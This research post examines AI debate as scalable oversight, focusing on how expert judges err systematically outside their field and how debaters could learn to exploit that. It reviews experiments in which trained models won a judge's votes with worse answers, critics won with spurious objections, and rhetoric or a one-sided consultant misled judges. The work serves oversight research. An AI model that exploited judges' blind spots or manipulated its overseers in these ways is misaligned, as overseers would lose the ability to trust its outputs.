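*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post by the institute, explores whether a debate could still work if the judge gets some answers wrong. It assumes that the judge is wrong about at most a small share of questions, but that nobody knows which. Bob can then overrule the judge on any questions he likes, up to that share, and Alice wins only if her argument survives. A reader objected that Bob might be able to use all his overrulings on the few answers that matter.

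This objection is more serious when the judge specialises in one field. Suppose 5% of the questions that oncologists normally answer are statistical, and a cautious developer lets Bob overrule 5% of the answers in case the oncologist gets all the statistical ones wrong. Bob could then overrule every statistical answer in the debate, so an honest Alice could never win with an argument that depended on statistics, however good. A smaller allowance would let her win, but would also let a dishonest Alice exploit some of the oncologist's mistakes.

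### Why the errors repeat

Experts tend to make systematic errors outside their field because they lack the same knowledge every time. An oncologist who misreads a table because of tiredness might read it correctly the next day, but one who has never learned about overdiagnosis will probably miss it on both days, and so will colleagues with the same training. The errors may also consistently favor one side. Doctors who estimate the benefit of screening by subtracting survival rates will repeatedly overestimate it, which always helps the advocate of the test.

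Debaters can exploit an expert who only guesses outside their field. If a judge guessed in every debate, the debaters would learn nothing from the verdicts, but the oncologist in the model guesses only when the flaw is outside oncology. A false argument wins 10% of the time if its flaw is in oncology and 45% of the time if its flaw is in another field. No one can reliably predict a single verdict on a statistical flaw, but over a few hundred debates the difference in win rates would be obvious, and training would push the debaters toward false arguments with statistical flaws.

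The 55% figure could also describe two very different judges. One is unsure about every statistical argument and has a 55% chance of judging each one correctly. If 101 such judges made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 84% of the time. The other judge is always right about 55% of statistical arguments and always wrong about the rest. A vote among 101 judges with the same misconceptions would still be right only 55% of the time, and a debater that learned which arguments fooled them could win nearly every debate.

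Laypeople have misconceptions too, so the layperson's score might not stay at 55% either. Whether the oncologist or the layperson did worse would depend on whose misconceptions were easier to exploit. Medical training could remove some misconceptions and add others.

According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata showed in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that systematic errors like these could let dishonest debaters win. They think it is crucial to know how judges perform on the worst claims a debater could steer them toward, as well as on typical ones. They also suggest that a varied jury could reduce the problem, but expect a larger jury to help little if its members share the same biases.

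Errors that occur because a judge is outside their field are easier to predict than most others. Nobody can list in advance every fallacy that might persuade an oncologist, but a hospital that chooses an oncologist to judge a debate knows beforehand that the oncologist isn't a statistician. Debaters can use that knowledge to decide where to put a flaw in their argument, but it also helps the hospital decide which of the oncologist's verdicts to trust.

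## What experiments with AI debates have found

In several experiments, people read a debate on a subject they knew little about and chose between two answers. They chose correctly between 52% and 70% of the time. Nobody has measured how often an oncologist would recognize a statistical flaw in an AI debate.

Early experiments gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see. According to Carro and colleagues, Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate worked better than consultancy in this setting, and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between strong AI models helped weaker judges. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when nothing was hidden, debate had no consistent advantage over asking the judge directly. Debaters can make up for a hidden text by quoting from it, but quotations can't replace the statistical training that an oncologist lacks. Newer experiments come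 closer to testing this kind of gap in expertise.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten subjects, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and planets outside the solar system. One pair was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned them, and the false one was that it funded some research into them and then gave up. Each judge picked a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

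Among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after judging a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another 80 people questioned a single consultant instead. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, but the consultant raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

Debate seems to have moved people toward the truth rather than just changing their minds. Of the 54 people who started out wrong, 19 switched to the right answer, while only four of the 38 who started out right switched to the wrong one. But the judges' final accuracy was not impressive. They started below 50%, so about half of their gain only brought them up to 50%, and 92 random guesses would match or beat their final score about 9% of the time. The difference between the final scores for debate and consultancy could also easily be due to chance.

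Before the debate, judges also chose between two general claims, such as that humans have or haven't developed reliable supersonic aircraft. Accuracy rose from 20% to 44% among judges who chose the false claim, and from 62% to 70% among those who chose the true one. The groups were too small for either change to be statistically significant. Still, a doctor who believes that better survival proves that screening works resembles the judges who chose the false claim, so a debate might correct many such doctors but leave most of them wrong.

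The instructions probably made false statements easier to refute than they would be in practice, because the debater with the false statement had to base its whole case on the false general claim. In the debate about supersonic flight, it had to argue that no reliable supersonic airliner existed, while its opponent pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. An advocate of a screening test would never have to defend anything so easy to refute, and could start with true survival figures. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that fixed statements test how judges do on average rather than on the worst claims a debater could find. They also didn't have experts in the ten subjects check the statements.

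### Claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested AI debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o debated the claims, citing sources, and the judges could question them after each round.

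Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates. Across 448 consultancies, in which the consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. This is better evidence for debate than the experiment by Carro and colleagues, because it includes many more verdicts and accuracy started at nearly the same level in both conditions. However, the judges already knew something about the subject, since they had all lived through the pandemic.

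Debate improved sceptics' accuracy from 62% to 69%, the same gain as for people with mainstream views, whose accuracy rose from 64% to 71%. Sceptics started out almost as accurate as the others, so their general views can't have had much influence on which specific claims they accepted. People with false general beliefs about science did have poor final scores, but those beliefs affected their answers more directly. For example, a false belief about whether supersonic airliners exist leads almost directly to the wrong answer about American policy. For a hospital, an oncologist's general enthusiasm for screening may therefore matter less than whether they hold a specific false belief about survival rates.

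In 140 consultancies, a single adviser argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one. The judge gave up the right answer in about half of these. Among judges with mainstream views, 23% of all consultancies ended with the judge abandoning a right answer, compared with 9% of debates.

Debate also improved the judges' confidence ratings, but not by enough to make them very useful. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. A judge who always claimed 50% confidence would score 0.25. Since the judges were right in 70% of debates, they could have scored 0.21 by claiming 70% every time.

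### Advice from an AI that is usually right

Rahman and colleagues told their consultant which answer to defend. In ordinary use, an AI adviser would give its best answer, and people would have to work out when to believe it.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four questions each, one on contract law, one on the law of evidence, one on medicine, and one on the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could talk to GPT-3.5, which they knew was usually but not always right. When the researchers had asked it directly, it had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

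Talking to the AI raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting its original answers. When the AI's original answer was wrong, 72 of the 192 people still gave the right one. In 20 of those conversations, the AI had changed its answer. In 40 others, people noticed contradictions in its replies or pieced the answer together from several of them. This would help less against a debater that had learned to stay consistent.

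Half of the participants first read arguments that the AI had written for both answers, which is a bit like a one-round debate. Overall, they got 73% of the questions right, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They did better on the questions that the AI had got wrong, which are the ones that matter most to someone supervising an AI system, but the researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance.

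In a second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes researching each one online. For each question they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and half of them also got a list, written by GPT-4, of things to check. Those with the list got 73% right and those without it got 74%. After hours of research, both groups did no better than if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4. The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

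Recchia and colleagues also asked these freelancers whether they had any medical, legal or invented-language experience. None of the three made a significant difference to the results. Expertise may still have helped within its own subject, because the analysis averaged the effect of each kind of experience over all the subjects. A lawyer who did very well on contract law and badly on surgery and Lojban would have looked unremarkable. Researchers could use the same records to compare how people with experience in a subject did inside and outside it, if enough of the freelancers had such experience. That comparison would measure how well they checked an AI's answer, not how well they judged a debate.

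### Rhetoric inside a debate

None of these experiments compared plain arguments with more polished versions of the same arguments, but the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues did. It used rhetoric that had already swayed an AI judge and found an average shift of 8.6 points across four techniques. The estimates were 7.1 points for fallacies, 7.2 for jargon, 9.2 for anchoring and 11.1 for length. The experiment was too small to confirm any of these effects individually or to show whether they differed.

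Overall accuracy hid the effect completely. Judges were right just over 51% of the time in both the plain debates and the embellished ones.

Most judges couldn't tell when a debater was using rhetoric. After giving their verdicts, 55% of those who had read an embellished debate said they had noticed some bias in it, but so did 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% of those who read an embellished debate correctly identified the side that used rhetoric. These judges had voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. Spotting the rhetoric may have protected them, or people who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

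Experience didn't help either. People who said they knew the technique followed it as often as people who didn't, and experience of judging debates gave no reliable protection. People who were very familiar with detective stories picked the real culprit 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who weren't. That result was barely significant and was one of many comparisons, so it is weak evidence that familiarity with detective stories makes people worse at solving them. The measures of experience were also self-reported.

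Relying on physical evidence may not protect a judge from rhetoric. In one story, a thief in pointed heels leaves dents in a carpet while stealing a necklace, and a colonel with suspiciously large pockets is innocent. Of the people who explained their verdict by physical evidence, 85% correctly chose the thief, compared with 25% of the others. But across all four stories, people who relied on physical evidence still sided with the debater using rhetoric 69% of the time, about as often as everyone else. The samples are small, but the results suggest that an oncologist could have good reasoning habits and still be open to manipulation.

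High confidence was not a sign of accuracy here, since people who gave one of the top two confidence ratings were right less than half the time. Carro and colleagues found that confident people were more accurate. Among everyone who had judged the question under debate, including people who went on to discuss it with others, about 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who gave a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Maybe the detective stories contained more misleading clues, or maybe rhetoric makes people confident in wrong answers. In either case, a hospital can't assume that a confident verdict is safe just because confidence was a good sign in another set of debates.

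Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This is weak evidence that order matters, because the true side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, and the first two may have been easier. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by showing AI judges every debate in both orders. Gemma, a small open model, was right 68% of the time when the true side came first and 27% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable model, showed no significant effect of order.

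### When the judge is an AI model

Researchers can collect thousands of verdicts from AI judges at low cost, and can train debaters against those judges. A weak model judging a strong one is a little like an expert outside their field, because both have to assess arguments they couldn't have produced. But the weak model is usually worse than the debaters at everything, whereas an oncologist is very good at some parts of a debate and poor at others.

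Debate doesn't consistently help AI judges. When Carro and colleagues showed their debates to AI models, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. These models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to gain than the human judges.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation of when debate works. A strong model answered programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. Adding the critic clearly helped in three of the five pairs of models. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge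 did much less checking when there was a critic.

With only five pairs, this is no more than a plausible hypothesis, but it fits the oncologist's problem well. The oncologist can check a critic's claim that a treatment is too toxic for elderly patients, but may only be able to note that the debaters disagree about a trial's statistics. Elasky and colleagues also found that further rounds added almost nothing to the benefit of a single critique. That might not hold for a human judge who needs several explanations to understand an objection.

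A judge's weaknesses matter more when a model is trained on the judge's verdicts. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a model trained without a critic won more and more of the judge's votes while its answers got worse. With a critic limited to objections of 150 words, the judge's reliability stayed about the same for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%. A drawback of the word limit is that some valid objections take longer to explain, and an objection from an unfamiliar field may be one of them.

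This is encouraging, since the judge was weaker than the model it was helping to train. But Kenton and colleagues think debaters would probably learn to exploit the judge if nothing restricted them. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which the answers improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Both experiments were in mathematics, so they can't show whether debaters would learn to move an argument from a field the judge knows to one it doesn't.

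In an experiment by Rahman and colleagues, telling debaters about the judge gave the false side no overall advantage. AI judges took on the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of the study's human participants. They were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters had this description and 77.3% when they didn't. However, both debaters had the same information, neither had trained against that judge, and the description covered the judge's beliefs but not the gaps in their expertise.

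### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments had experts in a field, experts from other fields and laypeople judge the same debates. The human judges were mostly members of the public, and researchers grouped them by their beliefs or self-reported experience.

An oncologist would probably do at least as well as these judges in most debates about statistics, since people with scientific training keep some of their reasoning skills outside their field. They would probably also be safer with two debaters than with one adviser. The most likely exceptions are debates where medical training has taught them something misleading. It's much harder to say how they would do against debaters that had learned what oncologists tend to miss.

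A good experiment would use experts from two fields and give everyone the same debates. Some false arguments would contain a flaw in oncology and others a flaw in statistics, and the researchers would know where each flaw was. The results might look like these invented ones:

| Judges | Right when the flaw is in oncology | Right when the flaw is in statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Oncologists | 85% | 65% |
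| Statisticians | 60% | 80% |
| Laypeople | 55% | 55% |

Testing only oncologists would not rule out that the statistical flaws were harder for everyone. Testing both groups addresses this, because each debate is inside one group's field and outside the other's. In the table, experts are right 82.5% of the time on average in their own field and 62.5% outside it, a drop of 20 points. Outside their field, they are still 7.5 points more accurate than laypeople. If the real advantage were close to zero, that would support the case against a single expert judge, which suggests that experts outside their field are no more accurate than laypeople.

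The researchers would also need to include true arguments, to identify judges who reject whatever they don't understand. They could measure how much the debates helped by including a group that answered without reading one. They could also add rhetoric to one side of some debates, to test in the same experiment how much presentation influences judges.

The hardest case to test would be one in which debaters can choose where to put the flaw. Researchers could train one set of debaters on oncologists' verdicts and another on statisticians', then have both groups of experts judge both sets. If the debaters trained on oncologists' verdicts fooled oncologists more often than they fooled statisticians, they would have learned to exploit the limits of a particular field. Training on human verdicts would take far more of the experts' time than a single experiment, so researchers might have to start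 with AI judges that imitate each group's mistakes.

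## Dividing the judgment among several experts

A hospital that doesn't trust its oncologist to judge statistics could also appoint a statistician and a health economist. Together they would know most of what the screening debate depends on, so at least one judge would be likely to recognize any flaw the advocate tried to hide. But the hospital would still have to combine three opinions into one verdict, and some ways of doing that waste most of the expertise.

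### Voting or referral

Suppose the argument for the test is false because of one flaw in one of the three fields. As in the earlier model, the expert in that field has a 90% chance of recognizing the flaw, and the other two each have a 55% chance.

The hospital could take a majority vote. If the experts' errors are independent, the panel is right when the insider and at least one outsider recognize the flaw, or when the insider misses it and both outsiders recognize it. The chance of this is 0.9 × (1 − 0.45²) + 0.1 × 0.55², or about 75%.

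But both outsiders read the same debate, so the same rhetoric could sway them both. In the extreme case, they are always right or wrong together, so they decide every vote and the panel is right only 55% of the time.

The hospital could instead refer the disputed step to the specialist in that field and accept the answer, which would be right 90% of the time.

| Method | Outsiders' errors are independent | Outsiders always err together |
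|---|---|---|
| One of the three experts, picked at random | 67% | 67% |
| Majority vote | 75% | 55% |
| The right specialist decides | 90% | 90% |

An advocate facing a vote doesn't need to choose carefully which field to put the flaw in, because two of the three judges will be outsiders to that field. If the outsiders make the same mistakes, the hospital would do better to pick one expert at random than to let all three vote.

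AI judges tend to err together. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models that judged whether answers were correct, tested every possible jury of three from five models. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only slightly more often than the best single judge (89.55%), because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. An oncologist and an economist probably have less in common than two language models, but nobody seems to have measured how often experts from different fields are misled by the same argument.

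If the judges' errors are independent, voting is better than referral when each outsider has more than a 75% chance of recognizing the flaw. If a clear explanation from the opponent raised that chance to 85%, a vote would be right 95% of the time. However, both outsiders would have read the same explanation, so they might both misunderstand it.

Another option is to reject the test if any of the three experts objects. If their errors were independent, all three would miss a flaw only 2% of the time. But experts sometimes object to sound arguments too, and if each objected to 20% of them, the panel would reject 49%. Letting experts object only to steps in their own field would help, but if each wrongly objected 10% of the time, the panel would still reject 27% of sound arguments.

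Referral avoids most of these false alarms if the debate narrows to a single step, because then only one specialist has to rule. The prover-estimator debates that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed could produce steps small enough to refer. If the debaters can't narrow their dispute, the hospital has no single step to refer.

Specialists would also struggle to provide the thousands of verdicts that training might need. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe how to write experts' standards into an automated judge. A senior expert settles disagreements about particular cases, and a larger group votes on the deepest ones. Their automated judges agreed well with experts about the sources and neutrality of AI answers on the news. However, the researchers tested only this domain, and their organisation, Forum AI, builds such evaluations. An automated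 judge of statistics could rule on every statistical step in a debate, but debaters trained on its verdicts might learn its mistakes.

### Who decides which field a step belongs to

The 90% figure holds only if every step reaches the right specialist. If the hospital picks the right specialist 80% of the time, the verdict is right 83% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.55). Referral beats an independent majority vote as long as the hospital picks correctly more than about 57% of the time. That sounds easy, since picking at random would succeed a third of the time.

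Assigning each step of an argument to the right expert may not be easy for the steps that matter. An advocate with a flawed statistical argument would like an oncologist to judge it instead of a statistician, and can describe it in terms of patients, tumours and survival. A hospital could send ordinary steps to the right experts nearly every time and still send most of the flawed ones to the wrong expert.

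The debaters shouldn't decide alone which expert judges each step, since each would ask for the judge most likely to favour it. The specialists could each say whether a step falls within their field. A statistician would probably claim a dispute about five-year survival, but so might the oncologist, who sees such figures constantly. If both claimed it, the hospital would at least know that the step needs both of them. It would be worse if only the oncologist claimed it and the statistician never saw it.

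Letting either debater call for a second specialist seems sensible, because an honest debater could then ask a statistician to judge a statistical objection that had gone to the oncologist. But a dishonest debater could use the same rule to bring in an outsider after the right specialist had rejected its argument. If the two specialists disagreed, the hospital would again have to decide which expert to trust.

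Experts sometimes disagree about where a field ends. *Trading Zones Revisited* (2017), a paper on cooperation between scientific communities, describes how astronomers objected to the word "Observatory" in the name of LIGO, a gravitational-wave detector, because they considered the detector a physics experiment. Gravitational-wave physics has since been merging with astronomy, so a fixed list of which expert judges which subject would have gone out of date.

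### Asking each specialist for less

A specialist may be unable to answer a question that spans several fields but still know that the answer isn't in their own. A cardiologist can often say that a patient's illness isn't a heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to use such judgments to measure an AI system's accuracy.

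Their method uses multiple-choice questions in which each option falls in one specialist's field. For each question, the organizers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the option in that person's field is correct. A "yes" gives the right answer, an ordinary label, while a "no" rules out one option and is called a complementary label.

The AI system answers the same questions. A right answer always avoids the option that the specialist ruled out. If there are K options, a wrong answer hits it one time in K − 1, because the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones. If q is the share of AI answers that avoid the ruled-out option, the estimated accuracy is

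A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

Suppose there are four options and the AI avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time. Its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. A system with that accuracy is wrong 30% of the time, and a third of its wrong answers fall on the ruled-out option, so it picks that option 10% of the time and avoids it the other 90%.

A "no" is less informative than the right answer, so the estimate needs more "no" answers. Matching the precision of one ordinary label takes 1 + (K − 2)/A complementary labels, or about 3.9 in this example. A hospital that would have needed 100 right answers would need about 386 "no" answers instead.

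The formula depends on choosing the specialist at random. If the organizers instead asked about the most tempting wrong option, and an AI with 70% accuracy chose that option whenever it made a mistake, the AI would avoid the ruled-out option only 70% of the time. The formula would then put its accuracy at 10%.

The formula also magnifies specialists' mistakes. Suppose specialists wrongly say "no" to 10% of the answers that belong to them, and these errors are unrelated to the AI's. The estimate then falls from 70% to about 64%, though only about 3% of the "no" labels are wrong.

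Yin and colleagues tested the method on two tasks that resemble specialist work. In one, an AI system had to say which of 16 industries a Japanese company's financial report came from. Its estimated accuracy was 21.7% with ordinary labels, 26.6% with complementary labels, and 22.6% with the best-performing mixture of the two. In the other, it sorted medical abstracts by type of disease, and the corresponding estimates were 70.4%, 68.8% and 69.7%. The finance estimates were much noisier, as the formula predicts. With 16 options and such low accuracy, it takes roughly 65 complementary labels to match one ordinary label.

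No specialists took part in these tests. The researchers generated the labels from known answers, so the tests showed that the arithmetic works, but not that real doctors or analysts can reliably rule out their own area. The researchers also used the estimates to choose between automatically generated designs for AI agents, and the chosen designs did better than several that people had written.

The method measures accuracy over many questions, so a hospital can't use it to check whether one verdict is right. It also requires each option to belong to one field, and "adopt the screening test" belongs to several. The hospital could ask which field contains the flaw, with oncology, statistics and health economics as the options. But it would also need an option for "there is no flaw", which no single specialist could confirm.

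Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems can take this form. Their example is software debugging, where engineers responsible for different parts of a product can each say that a bug doesn't come from their part. If two parts work properly alone but fail together, every engineer can say this truthfully.

### Panels that vote and panels that talk

Carro and colleagues tested panels in the experiments on unfamiliar science described earlier. The human judges were all laypeople, so these panels didn't combine different kinds of expertise.

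The researchers tested voting by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and combining the answers each had already given alone. The groups' majority answers were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

Most of this improvement came from reading the debates. Across the three experiments that supplied the judges, individuals were right about 59% of the time after a debate. If three such people made independent errors, their majority would be right about 63% of the time, very close to the actual result for plain voting. Weighted voting got 47 groups right and plain voting got 45, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

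Discussion after the debate didn't help. In small groups, 127 people talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. Another 105 people each talked with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance, and they also became more confident.

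The table shows how often AI judges in the minority gave up their answer during discussion in two kinds of panel. In uniform panels, every judge was Claude Sonnet 4, but the researchers instructed some to hold a true general belief about the topic and others a false one. In diverse panels, the judges were different models with different invented backgrounds.

| Panel | Minority judge was right | Minority judge was wrong |
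|---|---|---|
| Three judges, uniform | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Three judges, diverse | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, uniform | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Seven judges, diverse | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Correct minorities gave way more often than mistaken ones in uniform panels, but less often in diverse panels. The effect of diversity was statistically clear only with seven judges. Discussion raised the accuracy of diverse seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. Requiring agreement lowered the accuracy of uniform three-judge panels from 49.0% to 44.0%.

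This matters for a panel of specialists because the only one who understands the disputed step could easily disagree with everyone else. The hospital should probably record each expert's verdict before they talk, to see whether the statistician started out alone. Human experts might handle this better than the AI judges did, since they would know which of them was the statistician and could defer to them. An oncologist and an economist also differ in what they know, whereas Carro and colleagues varied models and backgrounds together, so they can't say which made the difference.

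### Whether confidence is a safe weight

Confidence was a useful signal for these lay judges, perhaps because the confident ones knew something about the topic. But weighting their votes by confidence could do little to change the outcome. Their average confidence after a debate was 68 out of 100, so two average judges who agreed would outweigh a third who was completely certain.

If the judges' errors are independent, the best weight for each judge's vote is the logarithm of the odds that the judge is right. An insider who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1 and a weight of 2.2. An outsider who is right 55% of the time has a weight of 0.2, so two outsiders could not overrule the insider, and the panel would be right 90% of the time, the same as if the hospital had referred the step to the specialist.

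But these weights depend on which field the step belongs to. If the hospital gave each expert one fixed weight based on their average accuracy, all three would get the same weight, and the result would be a simple majority vote. Weighting votes by confidence seems to avoid this, because an expert could report high confidence inside their field and low confidence outside it.

Experts can't be relied on to do this. In Han and Dunning's quizzes, experts were confident even in their wrong answers about their own subjects. An oncologist who has quoted survival rates for years could well be more confident about them than a statistician who wants to see the trial data. A debater could also learn to raise the outsiders' confidence, as the single AI consultant did with lay judges.

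A safer choice would be to weight experts by their scores on test questions from the relevant field, as in Cooke's method. But the hospital would still need to know which field was relevant, which is also the main difficulty with referral.

### Steps that join two fields

Some flaws would get past even a perfect referral system. The health economist's calculation discussed earlier ignored the regular scans most of the hospital's patients already had. An economist asked to check it would see arithmetic that looks right. The oncologist could confirm that these patients have regular scans, but may never learn why the hospital's question matters to the calculation.

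The two experts need to talk, as Ballantyne recommends for anyone answering a question that spans two fields. The difficulty is how much of the other's field each has to learn first.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argue that people can become fluent in a field's language without being able to practise in that field. They call this interactional expertise. Collins spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. According to Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, he realized he had become so immersed in their language and culture that he could essentially pass as one of them.

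Collins and Evans tested this idea with an imitation game similar to the Turing test, in which an expert questions people and tries to identify the practitioner. Some of their first experiments involved colour-blind people, who have spent their lives among others talking about colours. *Experiments with interactional expertise* reports that people well socialized in a group's language were indistinguishable from its practitioners, while those who were not could be told apart.

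An oncologist with this kind of fluency could ask the economist what the calculation assumes about patients' existing care, understand the reply and see the problem. According to *Experiments with interactional expertise*, peer review, review committees and interdisciplinary projects already work this way.

However, fluency in a field's language is a poor reason to overrule its practitioners. *Expertise revisited I* (2016) recounts how Harry Collins tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis for himself and ended up in a heated argument with the physicists. The paper calls his attempt futile and perhaps misguided. An oncologist who has learned to talk like a statistician could make the same mistake while feeling more qualified to judge than before.

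The imitation games suggest that someone can talk like a practitioner without being able to do the work. If so, a specialist can't conclude from an AI debater's fluency that its analysis is sound.

*Trading Zones Revisited* describes a more ambitious arrangement. Before physicists had detected gravitational waves, some former astrophysicists joined the gravitational-wave community, learned its language and acted as emissaries from their old field. A biostatistician who has worked on cancer trials for years could play a similar role on a panel. But four fields make six pairs and ten make 45, and a hospital is unlikely to find someone for each pair who is fluent in both fields.

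### Teaching the judge some economics

Sending a judge on a short course would be much cheaper, and American courts have tried this. Baye and Wright (2011), in *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?*, studied 714 decisions from 1996 to 2006 in antitrust cases, which concern mergers, price-fixing and other threats to competition. Judges in such cases often have to choose between economists hired by opposing sides, much as an oncologist has to choose between two AI debaters. In an earlier survey of 42 antitrust economists, only 24% thought judges usually understood the economic issues.

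Some of the judges had taken basic economics courses, typically two and a half weeks long, at a centre at George Mason University. Baye and Wright couldn't observe directly whether a verdict was mistaken, so they used appeals as a sign of possible error. They reasoned that the parties had economists to advise them and wouldn't pay for an appeal unless they thought the judge had gone wrong.

Baye and Wright counted a case as economically complex if the judge's opinion used any of 14 terms, such as "regression" or "game theory". Parties appealed 50.5% of decisions in complex cases and 26.2% in simple ones. After adjusting for the type of case, the type of plaintiff, the court and the year, they found that parties appealed decisions by judges with economics training about 10 percentage points less often in simple cases. They found no detectable benefit from training in complex cases. The number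 of antitrust opinions a judge had previously written also made little difference.

This suggests that a short course could help an oncologist with lead-time bias but not with a disputed statistical model. The evidence isn't strong, though. Judges chose whether to attend, so those who did may already have been more interested in economics, and the result for simple cases was only marginally significant in most of the analyses. The estimate for complex cases was too imprecise to rule out a benefit as large as the one in simple cases. Wright also worked at the university that ran the courses. Finally, whether a party appeals can depend on how much money is at stake or how it rates its chances, as well as on whether the judge made a mistake.

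Baye and Wright think more advanced training or court-appointed experts would be more likely to improve decisions in complex cases. American judges can already appoint a neutral expert, which is fairly close to referring a disputed step to a specialist, but none appointed one in the 714 decisions.
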